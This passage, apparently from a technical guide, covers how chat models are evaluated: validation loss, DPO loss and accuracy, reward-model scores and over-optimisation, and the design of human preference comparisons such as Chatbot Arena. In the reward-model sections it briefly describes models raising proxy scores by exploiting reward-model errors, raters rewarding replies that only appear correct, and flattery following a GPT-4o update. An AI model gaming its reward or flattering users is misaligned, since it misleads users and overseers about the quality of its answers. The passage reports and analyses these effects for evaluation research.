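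Differences between tokenizers probably don't explain the disagreement that O'Neill and colleagues found. Llama's tokenizer produced fewer tokens on three of the four tasks and about the same number on the fourth. Where Llama had the lower loss per token, converting to bits per byte would have left its lead about the same or made it larger, but its grades were still worse.

Pretraining is a more likely explanation. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models on ten datasets in various ways, producing more than 1,000 models. They recorded the log-likelihoods that 757 of these models assigned to 1,950 benchmark questions, and used them to place similar models close together on a map. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by fine-tuning data. A comparison of loss across families may therefore mostly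 reflect the base models' pretraining data.

Model families also differ in style. Suppose the reference replies answer immediately, while one model nearly always opens with a friendly sentence and gives the reference's first token a probability of 1%. That token adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, or 0.036 per token over a 129-token reply. This is larger than many of the differences developers use to choose between models, but a customer might like the friendly opening or not notice it.

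O'Neill and colleagues found another measure, flatness, that at first seemed to work across families. A model is flatter if its loss changes less when its weights change slightly. Across the nine models, flatter ones got better grades, with a correlation of magnitude 0.90. But larger models were also flatter, and the correlation fell to about 0.15 once the researchers accounted for size.

A similar effect may partly explain why lower perplexity went with better replies in Meena, since larger models and longer training usually improve both prediction and conversation. This wouldn't matter to a developer who only wanted to pick the best version, but lowering perplexity in some other way, such as by imitating the reference writers' habits more closely, might not improve the replies.

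### Fine-tuning and retrieval in human tests

Roller and colleagues provide smaller-scale evidence from human raters. They fine-tuned their 2.7-billion-parameter model on four datasets of conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy. Its average perplexity on held-out replies from those datasets fell from 13.7 to 9.0. People preferred the pretrained model to Meena in 53% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model to Meena in 75%. The large drop in loss came with much better replies, presumably because the reference replies had qualities that the raters liked.

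Their "retrieve and refine" models, which retrieve an existing reply and add it to the prompt before writing their own, are harder to interpret. The models tended to ignore the retrieved reply, so during training the researchers sometimes replaced it with the reference reply, which taught the models to copy. On held-out data, the retrieved reply usually differs from the reference, so copying it takes probability away from the reference. This probably explains why retrieval slightly raised the 90-million-parameter model's perplexity.

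Despite its higher perplexity, people preferred the retrieval version by 60% to 40% when they compared conversations that each model had with itself, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In conversations with people, the retrieval version had a significant lead when both models used standard beam search. That lead shrank to 56% to 44% when both models had a minimum reply length.

With the larger model, retrieval raised perplexity from 9.0 to 9.8 and didn't improve results against Meena, where the retrieval version won 70% of comparisons and the plain version won 75%. So once the decoder stopped producing very short replies, choosing the plain model for its lower perplexity would have done no clear harm at either size. This makes the retrieval result weak evidence that loss ranks these models wrongly in general.

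### Whose perplexity, and on which text

Harada and colleagues write that "perplexity consistently predicts SFT effectiveness", but this is not an argument for choosing checkpoints by validation loss, because they measured the base model's perplexity on the training data before any fine-tuning. For many of their models and benchmarks, training on datasets where the base model had lower perplexity led to larger improvements.

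This measure could help a developer choose between datasets before training. It predicted improvement better than either the average length of the examples or the similarity between the training data's subject matter and the benchmark's. It can't rank the checkpoints in a training run, because they all start from the same base model and use the same data, and so have the same value.

Harada and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, ten with answer keys or automatic tests and two graded by model judges, so the results don't show which datasets produce replies that people prefer. The ten training datasets also differed in subject, length and origin, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of perplexity. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, improved most scores, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most of them.

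The rule must also fail at the extreme, because a model learns nothing from text it already predicts perfectly. Very unfamiliar data can be useful too, as in Li and colleagues' word-puzzle experiments.

### Loss before fine-tuning

Pretraining loss is sometimes used to compare models too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He is concerned with progress in pretraining, but a better pretrained model might also make a better chatbot after fine-tuning.

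In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, Giles Thomas tested this on a small scale with two of OpenAI's GPT-2 models and 11 similar models trained for the project. Thomas measured each model's loss on held-out general text, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to test instructions. To keep the scoring consistent, Thomas gave GPT-5.4 the answers from all the models together.

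The two OpenAI models had the lowest losses and the best scores. But the model with the fourth-lowest loss came last, and the one with the highest loss came fifth. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher scores was 0.47 for all 13 models and 0.40 for the nine that trained on the same collection of web text. With only nine models, a correlation that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

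The models that came last and third started with the same weights and training settings but were trained on different hardware, which processed the batches differently. Their losses were close, at 3.58 and 3.54, but their average scores were 11.9 and 18.7. The gap in scores remained when Thomas fine-tuned every model for exactly four or exactly seven epochs. Thomas suspects that some pretrained models are worse starting points for fine-tuning than one would expect from their loss, but found no way to confirm it.

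The model that came fifth had trained on web pages selected for their educational value. Its loss on general text may be high partly because its training data differed from the test text. It could still have learned facts that helped it respond to instructions.

These models are very small by current standards, and Thomas didn't record validation loss on reference replies, so the experiment doesn't test that measure. The experiment does suggest that a developer shouldn't choose between similar pretrained models based on a difference of a few hundredths of a nat in loss without fine-tuning them and reading the results.

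### What to hold fixed

Before using loss to rank fine-tuned models, a developer should check that they share the following:

- The same held-out prompts and reference replies, with the same rules for masking and averaging. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variance in final loss, while learning rate and batch size each explained 7% at most.
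- The same tokenizer. Bits per byte can correct for different tokenizers, but not for differences in pretraining or style.
- The same base model, or at least the same family. The evidence for comparing different sizes within a family is reasonable, but it comes mostly from Meena and from models that O'Neill and colleagues hadn't yet fine-tuned.
- The same training data and tuning method. Otherwise, one model may have a lower loss only because its training replies resembled the references more closely, or because full fine-tuning fits the data slightly better than LoRA.
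- The same number of epochs, because repeated passes can raise the loss without making the replies worse.
- The same decoder, with settings that don't handicap either model.

The difference in loss also has to be large enough to affect the replies. O'Neill and colleagues replaced AdamW, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), with the newer Muon. Across the four tasks, Muon's best loss was never higher than AdamW's and at most 0.012 nats lower. The average task grades differed by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to detect with 200 prompts per task. The difference was larger on IFEval, the test of general instructions, where Muon's models scored 9 points higher on average.

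## Loss and reward scores in models trained on preferences

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training. After this stage, the loss on demonstrations (the reference replies from supervised fine-tuning) is a poor measure of reply quality, because it usually rises as the replies improve. Developers can instead use the loss from preference training or the scores a reward model gives the new replies. These measures are closer to human preferences, but they can keep improving while the replies get worse.

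### Why better replies raise the loss on demonstrations

Let p be the distribution of replies that the demonstrators would write to a prompt x, and let π be the model's distribution. The expected loss on a whole reply is

$$E_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the demonstrators' replies are, and training the model can't change it. If the SFT model matches the demonstrators exactly, the KL divergence is zero and the loss is as low as possible, so any shift towards replies that people like better must raise the loss.

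Real SFT models are never exact matches, so preference training could lower the loss by removing a fault that the demonstrators don't have, such as occasional gibberish. But nothing in the usual objective favours matching the demonstrators more closely. The objective is to maximise the average reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, π_ref:

$$\max_\pi \; E_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

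Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward multiplies a reply's probability, relative to the other replies, by exp(1/β). That is about 7.4 if β is 0.5 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

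Suppose an SFT model has copied its demonstrators perfectly, giving a plain reply 80% of the time and a clearer one 20%. The clearer reply has a reward one unit higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer it 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the optimal model gives the clearer reply 65% of the time and beats the SFT model in 60% of comparisons. Its loss on the demonstrations rises from 0.50 to 0.92 nats per reply.

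A higher loss doesn't show that a model has improved either. A model that gave the plain reply 99% of the time would have almost the same loss (0.93) but would win only 46% of comparisons with the SFT model.

The same conflict appears if a developer leaves the SFT model unchanged and has a perfectly consistent judge pick the best of 16 sampled replies to each prompt. If there are no ties, the chosen reply beats a single new sample 94% of the time, but the combined system's loss on demonstrations is higher than the SFT model's by 16 − 1 − ln 16, or 12.2 nats per reply. For a 500-token reply, that could raise the loss per token from 1.00 to 1.02, and a developer who selected by loss would reject the much better system.

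### What the DPO loss measures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on people's choices without a separate reward model and without generating replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from a fixed set of pairs, where y_w is the reply people chose and y_l the one they rejected:

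$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -E\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - u(y_l)\,]\big)\right]$$

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and u(y) is a reply's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under π_ref. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Giving each reply a 50% chance of being the chosen one produces the same loss.

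On held-out pairs, the DPO loss measures how well the changes in the model's probabilities predict which reply people chose. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen reply's log-ratio is −10 and the rejected reply's is −40. The difference is 30, multiplying by β gives 3, and the loss is −log σ(3), or about 0.049. The loss is very low, but the reply that people preferred has become about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, which could be better than both of them or could be nonsense. Log-ratios of +10 and −20 would give the same loss, but the preferred reply would have become about 22,000 times more likely.

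Developers often report an accuracy as well, which can mean reward accuracy or ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply has the higher log-ratio. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the model gives the chosen reply the higher probability, and it is the subject of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).

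Suppose the chosen reply is longer and starts with a log-probability of −200, while the rejected reply starts at −150. After training, they are at −210 and −190. This pair is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove a formula by which the loss on this pair would have to fall from 0.049 to below 0.007 for the chosen reply to become more probable than the rejected one.

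A win rate depends on the replies the model generates, while the DPO loss is computed on fixed pairs of replies that the model may never generate. *Preference learning made easy* points out that a model can get better at ranking these pairs while shifting probability to bad replies that aren't in the data.

Drawing new pairs from the model throughout training would remove that problem, but the loss would still measure how well the model predicts people's choices, not its win rate. If people split evenly over a pair, even a perfect predictor has an expected loss of 0.69. If they split 90 to 10, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.33, whichever reply they favour. The loss could therefore fall just because people's choices had become easier to predict.

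### DPO loss and accuracy compared with win rates

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of well-known chat models and found that most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40% and Zephyr 7B, a DPO model, scored 42%, both worse than chance. The scores were low partly because longer replies have lower probabilities and the replies people prefer tend to be longer. Adjusting for length raised the two scores to 53% and 54%. A perfectly optimised model would have scored above 95% with typical settings. Since these chat models were popular, the results suggest that a model can be useful without ranking the pairs correctly.

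One study followed a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through one epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge its replies to 500 prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have missed the one with the highest win rate.

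Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. As models moved further from the SFT model, win rates usually rose and then fell. Models with a weak KL penalty often did best after only a quarter of an epoch.

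For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was about as uninformative as reward accuracy.

The result for loss is less surprising than it looks, because β is part of the formula. The model in the earlier example has a loss of 0.049 with β at 0.1, but the same probabilities give 0.55 with β at 0.01, so losses from runs with different β aren't comparable. Changing β doesn't affect whether the chosen reply has the higher log-ratio, so it can't explain why reward accuracy failed too. It also doesn't affect the results of Chen and colleagues, who followed a single run.

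The opposite kind of mismatch appeared in the development of Zephyr. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations and then applied DPO to 64,000 prompts with ranked replies. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. But the chat scores continued to improve:

| | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
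|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Extra epochs of DPO training raised the scores only when supervised fine-tuning had lasted one epoch, and lowered them when it had lasted longer. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and had also rated the replies in the DPO training data, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models trained on its outputs.

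Zephyr improved over three epochs, whereas some of the Pythia models started getting worse within the first. The base models, data and settings all differed, so it is hard to say why. Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model and a stronger KL penalty both delay the decline. A developer can't assume that a number of epochs that was safe in one project will be safe in another.

### Making the preferred replies more likely

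Because DPO can make the preferred replies less likely, some developers add ordinary log-likelihood on those replies to the training objective. This may not be necessary. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) explain that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies first, so these replies resemble samples from it. The replies' average log-ratio is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive and has to fall as the model moves away from the reference, for the same reason that the loss on demonstrations has to rise. In the study's experiments, win rates first improved and then declined as the preferred replies became less likely.

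Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this more directly at Cohere with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each, and recorded the average log-likelihood of preferred replies in held-out pairs. To measure quality, they used a reward model to compare each model's replies to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chatbots, and converted the score differences into win probabilities.

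Neither a higher likelihood for preferred replies nor a larger gap between preferred and rejected replies reliably improved the win probability. The best results were often in the middle of the range. A curve that could rise and fall fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. With DPO and IPO, models with very large gaps got worse after about 1,000 training steps.

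Likelihood was more informative about factual recall. On two sets of trivia questions, models that gave the preferred replies a higher likelihood also answered more accurately. Shi and colleagues think that a somewhat lower likelihood makes replies more varied, which helps with open-ended prompts but not with recalling facts. Developers might therefore choose different checkpoints for a reference tool and a writing assistant.

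Shi and colleagues also found two warning signs that a developer can compute without a judge. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens rose and then fell, often changing direction at about the same time as the win probability. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so the model became more likely to pick an odd token and could switch languages mid-reply. These signs look useful for deciding when to run a proper comparison, although they weren't tested against human votes.

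Another approach is to skip DPO and fine-tune on the winner of each pair. *Preference learning made easy* calculates how well this could work if the training reached the lowest possible loss and all the pairs came from the original model. Let q be a reply's chance of beating another random reply from the original model. The fine-tuned model's win rate against the original would be

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,E_x\left[\mathrm{Var}(q)\right]$$

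With a perfectly consistent judge and no ties, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. Inconsistent judges would lower the win rate below that. The best of 16 replies, picked by the same judge, would win 94% of the time, so even a model with a perfect loss on the preferred replies can have a lot of room for improvement.

Tunstall and colleagues gave the SFT version of Zephyr another epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked replies from their preference data. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 85.7% to 78.5%. One epoch of DPO on the same dataset improved the MT-Bench score substantially and left the AlpacaEval win rate about the same.

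### The reward model's score as a middle measure

A reward model scores replies that the chat model has generated, so its scores, unlike validation loss, can reflect a bad decoder or a habit of rambling. Scoring fifty checkpoints also takes little compute. But the scores are predictions of what people would choose, and the reward model learned to make them from replies that may differ from the new ones.

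Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose the InstructGPT SFT checkpoint after finding that validation loss was a poor guide. This was fairly safe because supervised fine-tuning had not trained the checkpoints to score well. The reward model's mistakes are also unlikely to affect a choice among a few checkpoints based on their average scores. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it makes thousands of small changes to the model to raise its score, and some will raise it by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

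*Preference learning made easy* gives some evidence that scores on generated replies can be a good guide even during this kind of training. Across 72 combinations of dataset, objective and settings, a better training loss went with a higher win rate on test prompts. The loss combined scores for generated replies with a KL penalty, so it was much closer to a win rate than the DPO loss is. The reported significance level implies a correlation of roughly 0.45, which is useful but far from decisive. A trained model supplied both the preference labels and the final win rates, and human raters might have been harder to predict.

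### What happens when a model trains against the score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a developer can raise a reward model's score before the replies get worse. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, in place of human raters because the work would have required an enormous number of human votes.

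The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the one it scored higher in each. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter chat model for a proxy's score while tracking its gold score. The proxy stood in for an ordinary reward model, and the gold score for what people really want.

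They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both raised the proxy score throughout, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

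The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a developer can calculate d from n instead of measuring it. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the best choice would be n = 12. At about n = 1,400, the selected replies would be no better than a single random sample, although their proxy scores would be much higher.

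Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The proxy and gold scores can separate for several reasons, the simplest of which is noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error with the same variance, and both follow normal distributions, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind doesn't explain why the gold score would fall. That requires another flaw, such as a proxy that has learned a rule that works on ordinary replies but fails on extreme ones. For example, longer replies may be better on average in the training pairs, and a proxy that learns to favour length will eventually favour replies that are far too long.

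Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline in gold score and raised its peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. A reward model's own validation loss may therefore help a developer choose between reward models, even though it gives little information about the chat model trained against them.

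Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the initial model, but it did not improve the gold score. The effect was much like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no training method can improve the average reward by more than

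$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

where ρ is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If ρM is 1,000, the data can support an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.9. The formula also implies that a developer should allow the model to move further from its starting point as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

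To test how the peak gold score grows with the number of comparisons, M, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M alone explained 99.0%, and M itself explained only 57%. This test hardly distinguishes the first two, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Returns clearly diminish quickly, at least when a reward model replaces people. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences for future work.

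The same rise and fall probably happens with real preferences, since Stiennon and colleagues' raters saw it in summaries selected by a reward model.

### Finding the peak without a gold model

Outside such experiments, a developer has the proxy score but no gold score, and testing on new prompts doesn't solve this. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which new examples would reveal. An over-optimised model can get excellent reward scores on new prompts too, because the scores themselves are faulty.

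A second reward model can help check the scores from the first. In a 2022 Anthropic study that Lambert describes, the researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one for reinforcement learning and kept the other as a test. At first the chat model's scores rose on both, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer came with gains on the second. A developer who sees this has a good reason to stop training or to collect new data.

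Splitting the data probably does less harm than it seems to. If the achievable improvement is proportional to the square root of log M, using 50,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 reduces it by only about 3%. The bigger weakness is that both reward models learn from the same raters and often from similar replies. If both have learned to favor long replies, both scores will rise as the replies get longer, so disagreement between the scores is more informative than agreement.

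Fresh human comparisons can reveal mistakes that the two reward models share. The simplest test is to have people compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one. If the reward score has gone up but people prefer the earlier checkpoint, training has passed the peak. Detecting a 55% preference four times out of five takes about 785 comparisons by the formula given earlier, so a developer would probably run this test on only a few checkpoints. The second reward model's scores, or Shi and colleagues' warning signs, could help the developer choose which ones.

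Developers can also use the new votes to train a new reward model on the kinds of replies the chat model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting a distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model, would then add b·d·log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. They didn't test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, or a developer could improve the model without limit by using ever shorter rounds.

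Human votes are still only a substitute for what users want. Gao and colleagues point out that raters may choose a reply that merely appears to do what they intended, an error they couldn't detect with their gold model. Raters may also overrate supportive replies, which can encourage flattery like GPT-4o's after an April 2025 update. If the people who evaluate the final model have the same weaknesses as those who supplied the training data, its reward score and win rate can both rise while its advice gets worse.

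## How human preference comparisons are designed and corrected

A win rate depends on which prompts the models answer, who compares the replies, what those people see and how researchers combine their votes. Each choice can bias the result towards one model, and researchers know how to correct many of these biases. They have more trouble deciding what to do when people clearly prefer the worse model in a well-run comparison.

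### Choosing the prompts

Two models can be nearly equal on one kind of request and far apart on another. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several Chatbot Arena topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate was 97% on game programming in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. It would win 58% of the time on a test set with one of these programming prompts for every nine about films, and 92% if the proportions were reversed.

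Developers can get a realistic mix of prompts by sampling real requests. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried early InstructGPT models. They removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and took no more than 200 from any one customer, so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, which academic datasets tend to emphasise. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to models fine-tuned on two academic collections, FLAN and T0, in 78% and 79% of comparisons respectively. A test of only classification tasks might have produced a much smaller margin.

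Prompts from real users can still favour one of the models being compared. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for instruction-following models, whereas GPT-3 worked better when given a passage to continue. They therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

Test prompts can also resemble the training data too closely. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues split into two groups, one writing training prompts and the other writing 230 of the 300 test prompts. They admit that the groups had so much contact beforehand that their prompts shared some assumptions. This could have given LIMA a small advantage over rival chatbots.

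Visitors to Chatbot Arena supply the prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, whose requests may differ from those of a bank's customers. The mix of prompts also changes over time. In January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English. By mid-2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the share was slightly more than half, and about a quarter of new prompts involved coding. A model's score can therefore change even if the model and people's tastes stay the same.

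Some visitors send the same popular prompts over and over. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that finds the most frequently repeated prompts and keeps only a limited number of copies of each, which removes about 10% of votes. (Chatbot Arena began at Berkeley under a group called LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, which now goes by Arena.)

### Choosing the raters

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters, who were judging responses to other people's prompts, to infer the user's intention and skip any prompt that was too unclear. Skipping avoids wild guesses, but it leaves out the vague requests that a chatbot also has to handle. On Chatbot Arena, voters write their own prompts and know what they meant, but they may not notice a mistake in a response because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to.

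Chiang and colleagues tested this by having Berkeley graduate students judge 160 Arena battles again. The students didn't know which model had written which reply, and they spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts with a search engine. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to each judge.

| Opponent | Arena users | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
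| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The users picked the same winner as the experts, but by a smaller margin. They agreed with an individual expert on 73% to 83% of battles, while the two experts agreed with each other on 79% of battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% of those against Llama. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. Their votes produced win rates against GPT-3.5-Turbo that differ by the equivalent of about 100 Elo points, so careful judges can still disagree about how much better a model is.

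Screening doesn't necessarily make raters agree more. InstructGPT's main contractors had passed a test on recognising harmful replies and the preferences of different groups, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This second group had produced no training data, yet it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This makes it less likely that InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

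LIMA reports higher agreement rates, at 82% between crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and the researchers, and 78% between researchers, but its scoring rule also raises the agreement expected by chance. Raters could declare a tie, and Zhou and colleagues gave a pair half a point when exactly one of them did. Two people choosing at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would therefore score 56%, compared with 50% if they chose only between A and B. Each rate also comes from only 50 examples, so its standard error is between 5 and 6 percentage points, and the differences between the three rates are too small to mean much.

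### What disagreement means for prediction

If raters disagree, even a perfect judge will fail to predict some of their votes. Suppose a share q of raters would choose the more popular reply in a pair. Two randomly chosen raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best prediction of a random rater's choice is the reply that most raters prefer, which matches that choice with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, the 72.6% agreement rate between InstructGPT's raters implies that q is 83.6%, so no judge could predict a random rater's choice more accurately than that.

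The limit could be much lower. Perhaps everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs, and the raters split evenly on the rest. The agreement rate would still be about 72.6%, but the best judge could now predict only 72.6% of votes. Any other pattern of disagreement puts the limit somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%, as long as the raters are interchangeable. (A judge that knew each rater's personal tastes could do better.)

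InstructGPT's reward model predicted new contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, which by this calculation could have been either 3 or 14 percentage points below the limit. A developer can't work out from an agreement rate alone how much a better reward model could gain.

Collecting several votes per pair helps if q is 83.6% everywhere, because the majority of three raters then picks the more popular reply 93% of the time. If the raters split evenly, neither reply is more popular, and extra votes will only confirm that. So a developer who wants to know why raters disagree should collect repeated votes on at least some of the pairs.

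### What the raters see and what they are asked

Raters who know which model wrote a reply may vote based on the model's reputation. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but a rater can ask a model who made it. Arena uses a language model to find conversations in which raters try this, and discards them. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes.

The employees who tested Meena also knew which bot they were using, as Roller and colleagues complained. A greeting such as "Hi Meena!" could reveal the bot's name to anyone who later read the conversation.

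The side of the screen on which a reply appears also affects votes. Suppose people would prefer model A 60% of the time if position had no effect, but being on the left adds 0.2 to a reply's log-odds of winning. A would win 65% of comparisons on the left and 55% on the right. Randomising the order gives an average of 59.9%, which is close enough to 60%. Randomisation stops one model from benefiting more than the other, although individual votes are still biased.

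Raters who judge single replies can miss faults that appear only over a longer conversation, such as repetition or self-contradiction. Roller and colleagues used ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. In this method, a rater reads two complete conversations side by side and chooses between the chatbots.

ACUTE-Eval raters read existing conversations, so researchers can reuse them. Google hadn't released Meena, but it had released conversation logs, which Roller and colleagues used to compare Meena with their own chatbot. Someone who wanted help from the chatbot might notice different faults than a rater who only reads the conversation.

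The question raters are asked also affects the result. Li and colleagues tested different wordings to find the ones on which raters agreed most. Roller and colleagues' best model beat Meena 75% to 25% when they asked which speaker raters would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, but only 65% to 35% when they asked which speaker sounded more human.

To save money, Roller and colleagues made many of their early choices using conversations that each chatbot had with itself. Li and colleagues had found that results from such conversations correlated highly with results from conversations with people for most systems, but not all, so Roller and colleagues used conversations with people for their final tests.

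Instructions can change which reply raters prefer, even when the question stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something dangerous, the same contractor could reasonably choose a detailed answer under the first instructions and a refusal under the second.

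Raters who can declare a tie don't have to invent a preference, but grouping ties with wins can make a model look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA's replies were equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. If a tie counts as half a win, LIMA's win rate could be anywhere from 21.5%, if all of those cases were ties, to 43%, if all were wins.

### From votes to an Arena score

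Arena filters out some votes, then calculates scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the remaining votes at once. One filter removes people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In an early version, Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with how others had voted on the same pairs of models. They tested this method on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the 25 suspicious users and 1 of the 25 ordinary users.

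Arena also gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that appear often. Visitors see leading and new models more frequently, and their matches would otherwise have too much influence on the scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the scores stay unbiased no matter how often each model appears. Reweighting can reasonably be expected to correct for uneven sampling, but it can't supply comparisons that never took place.

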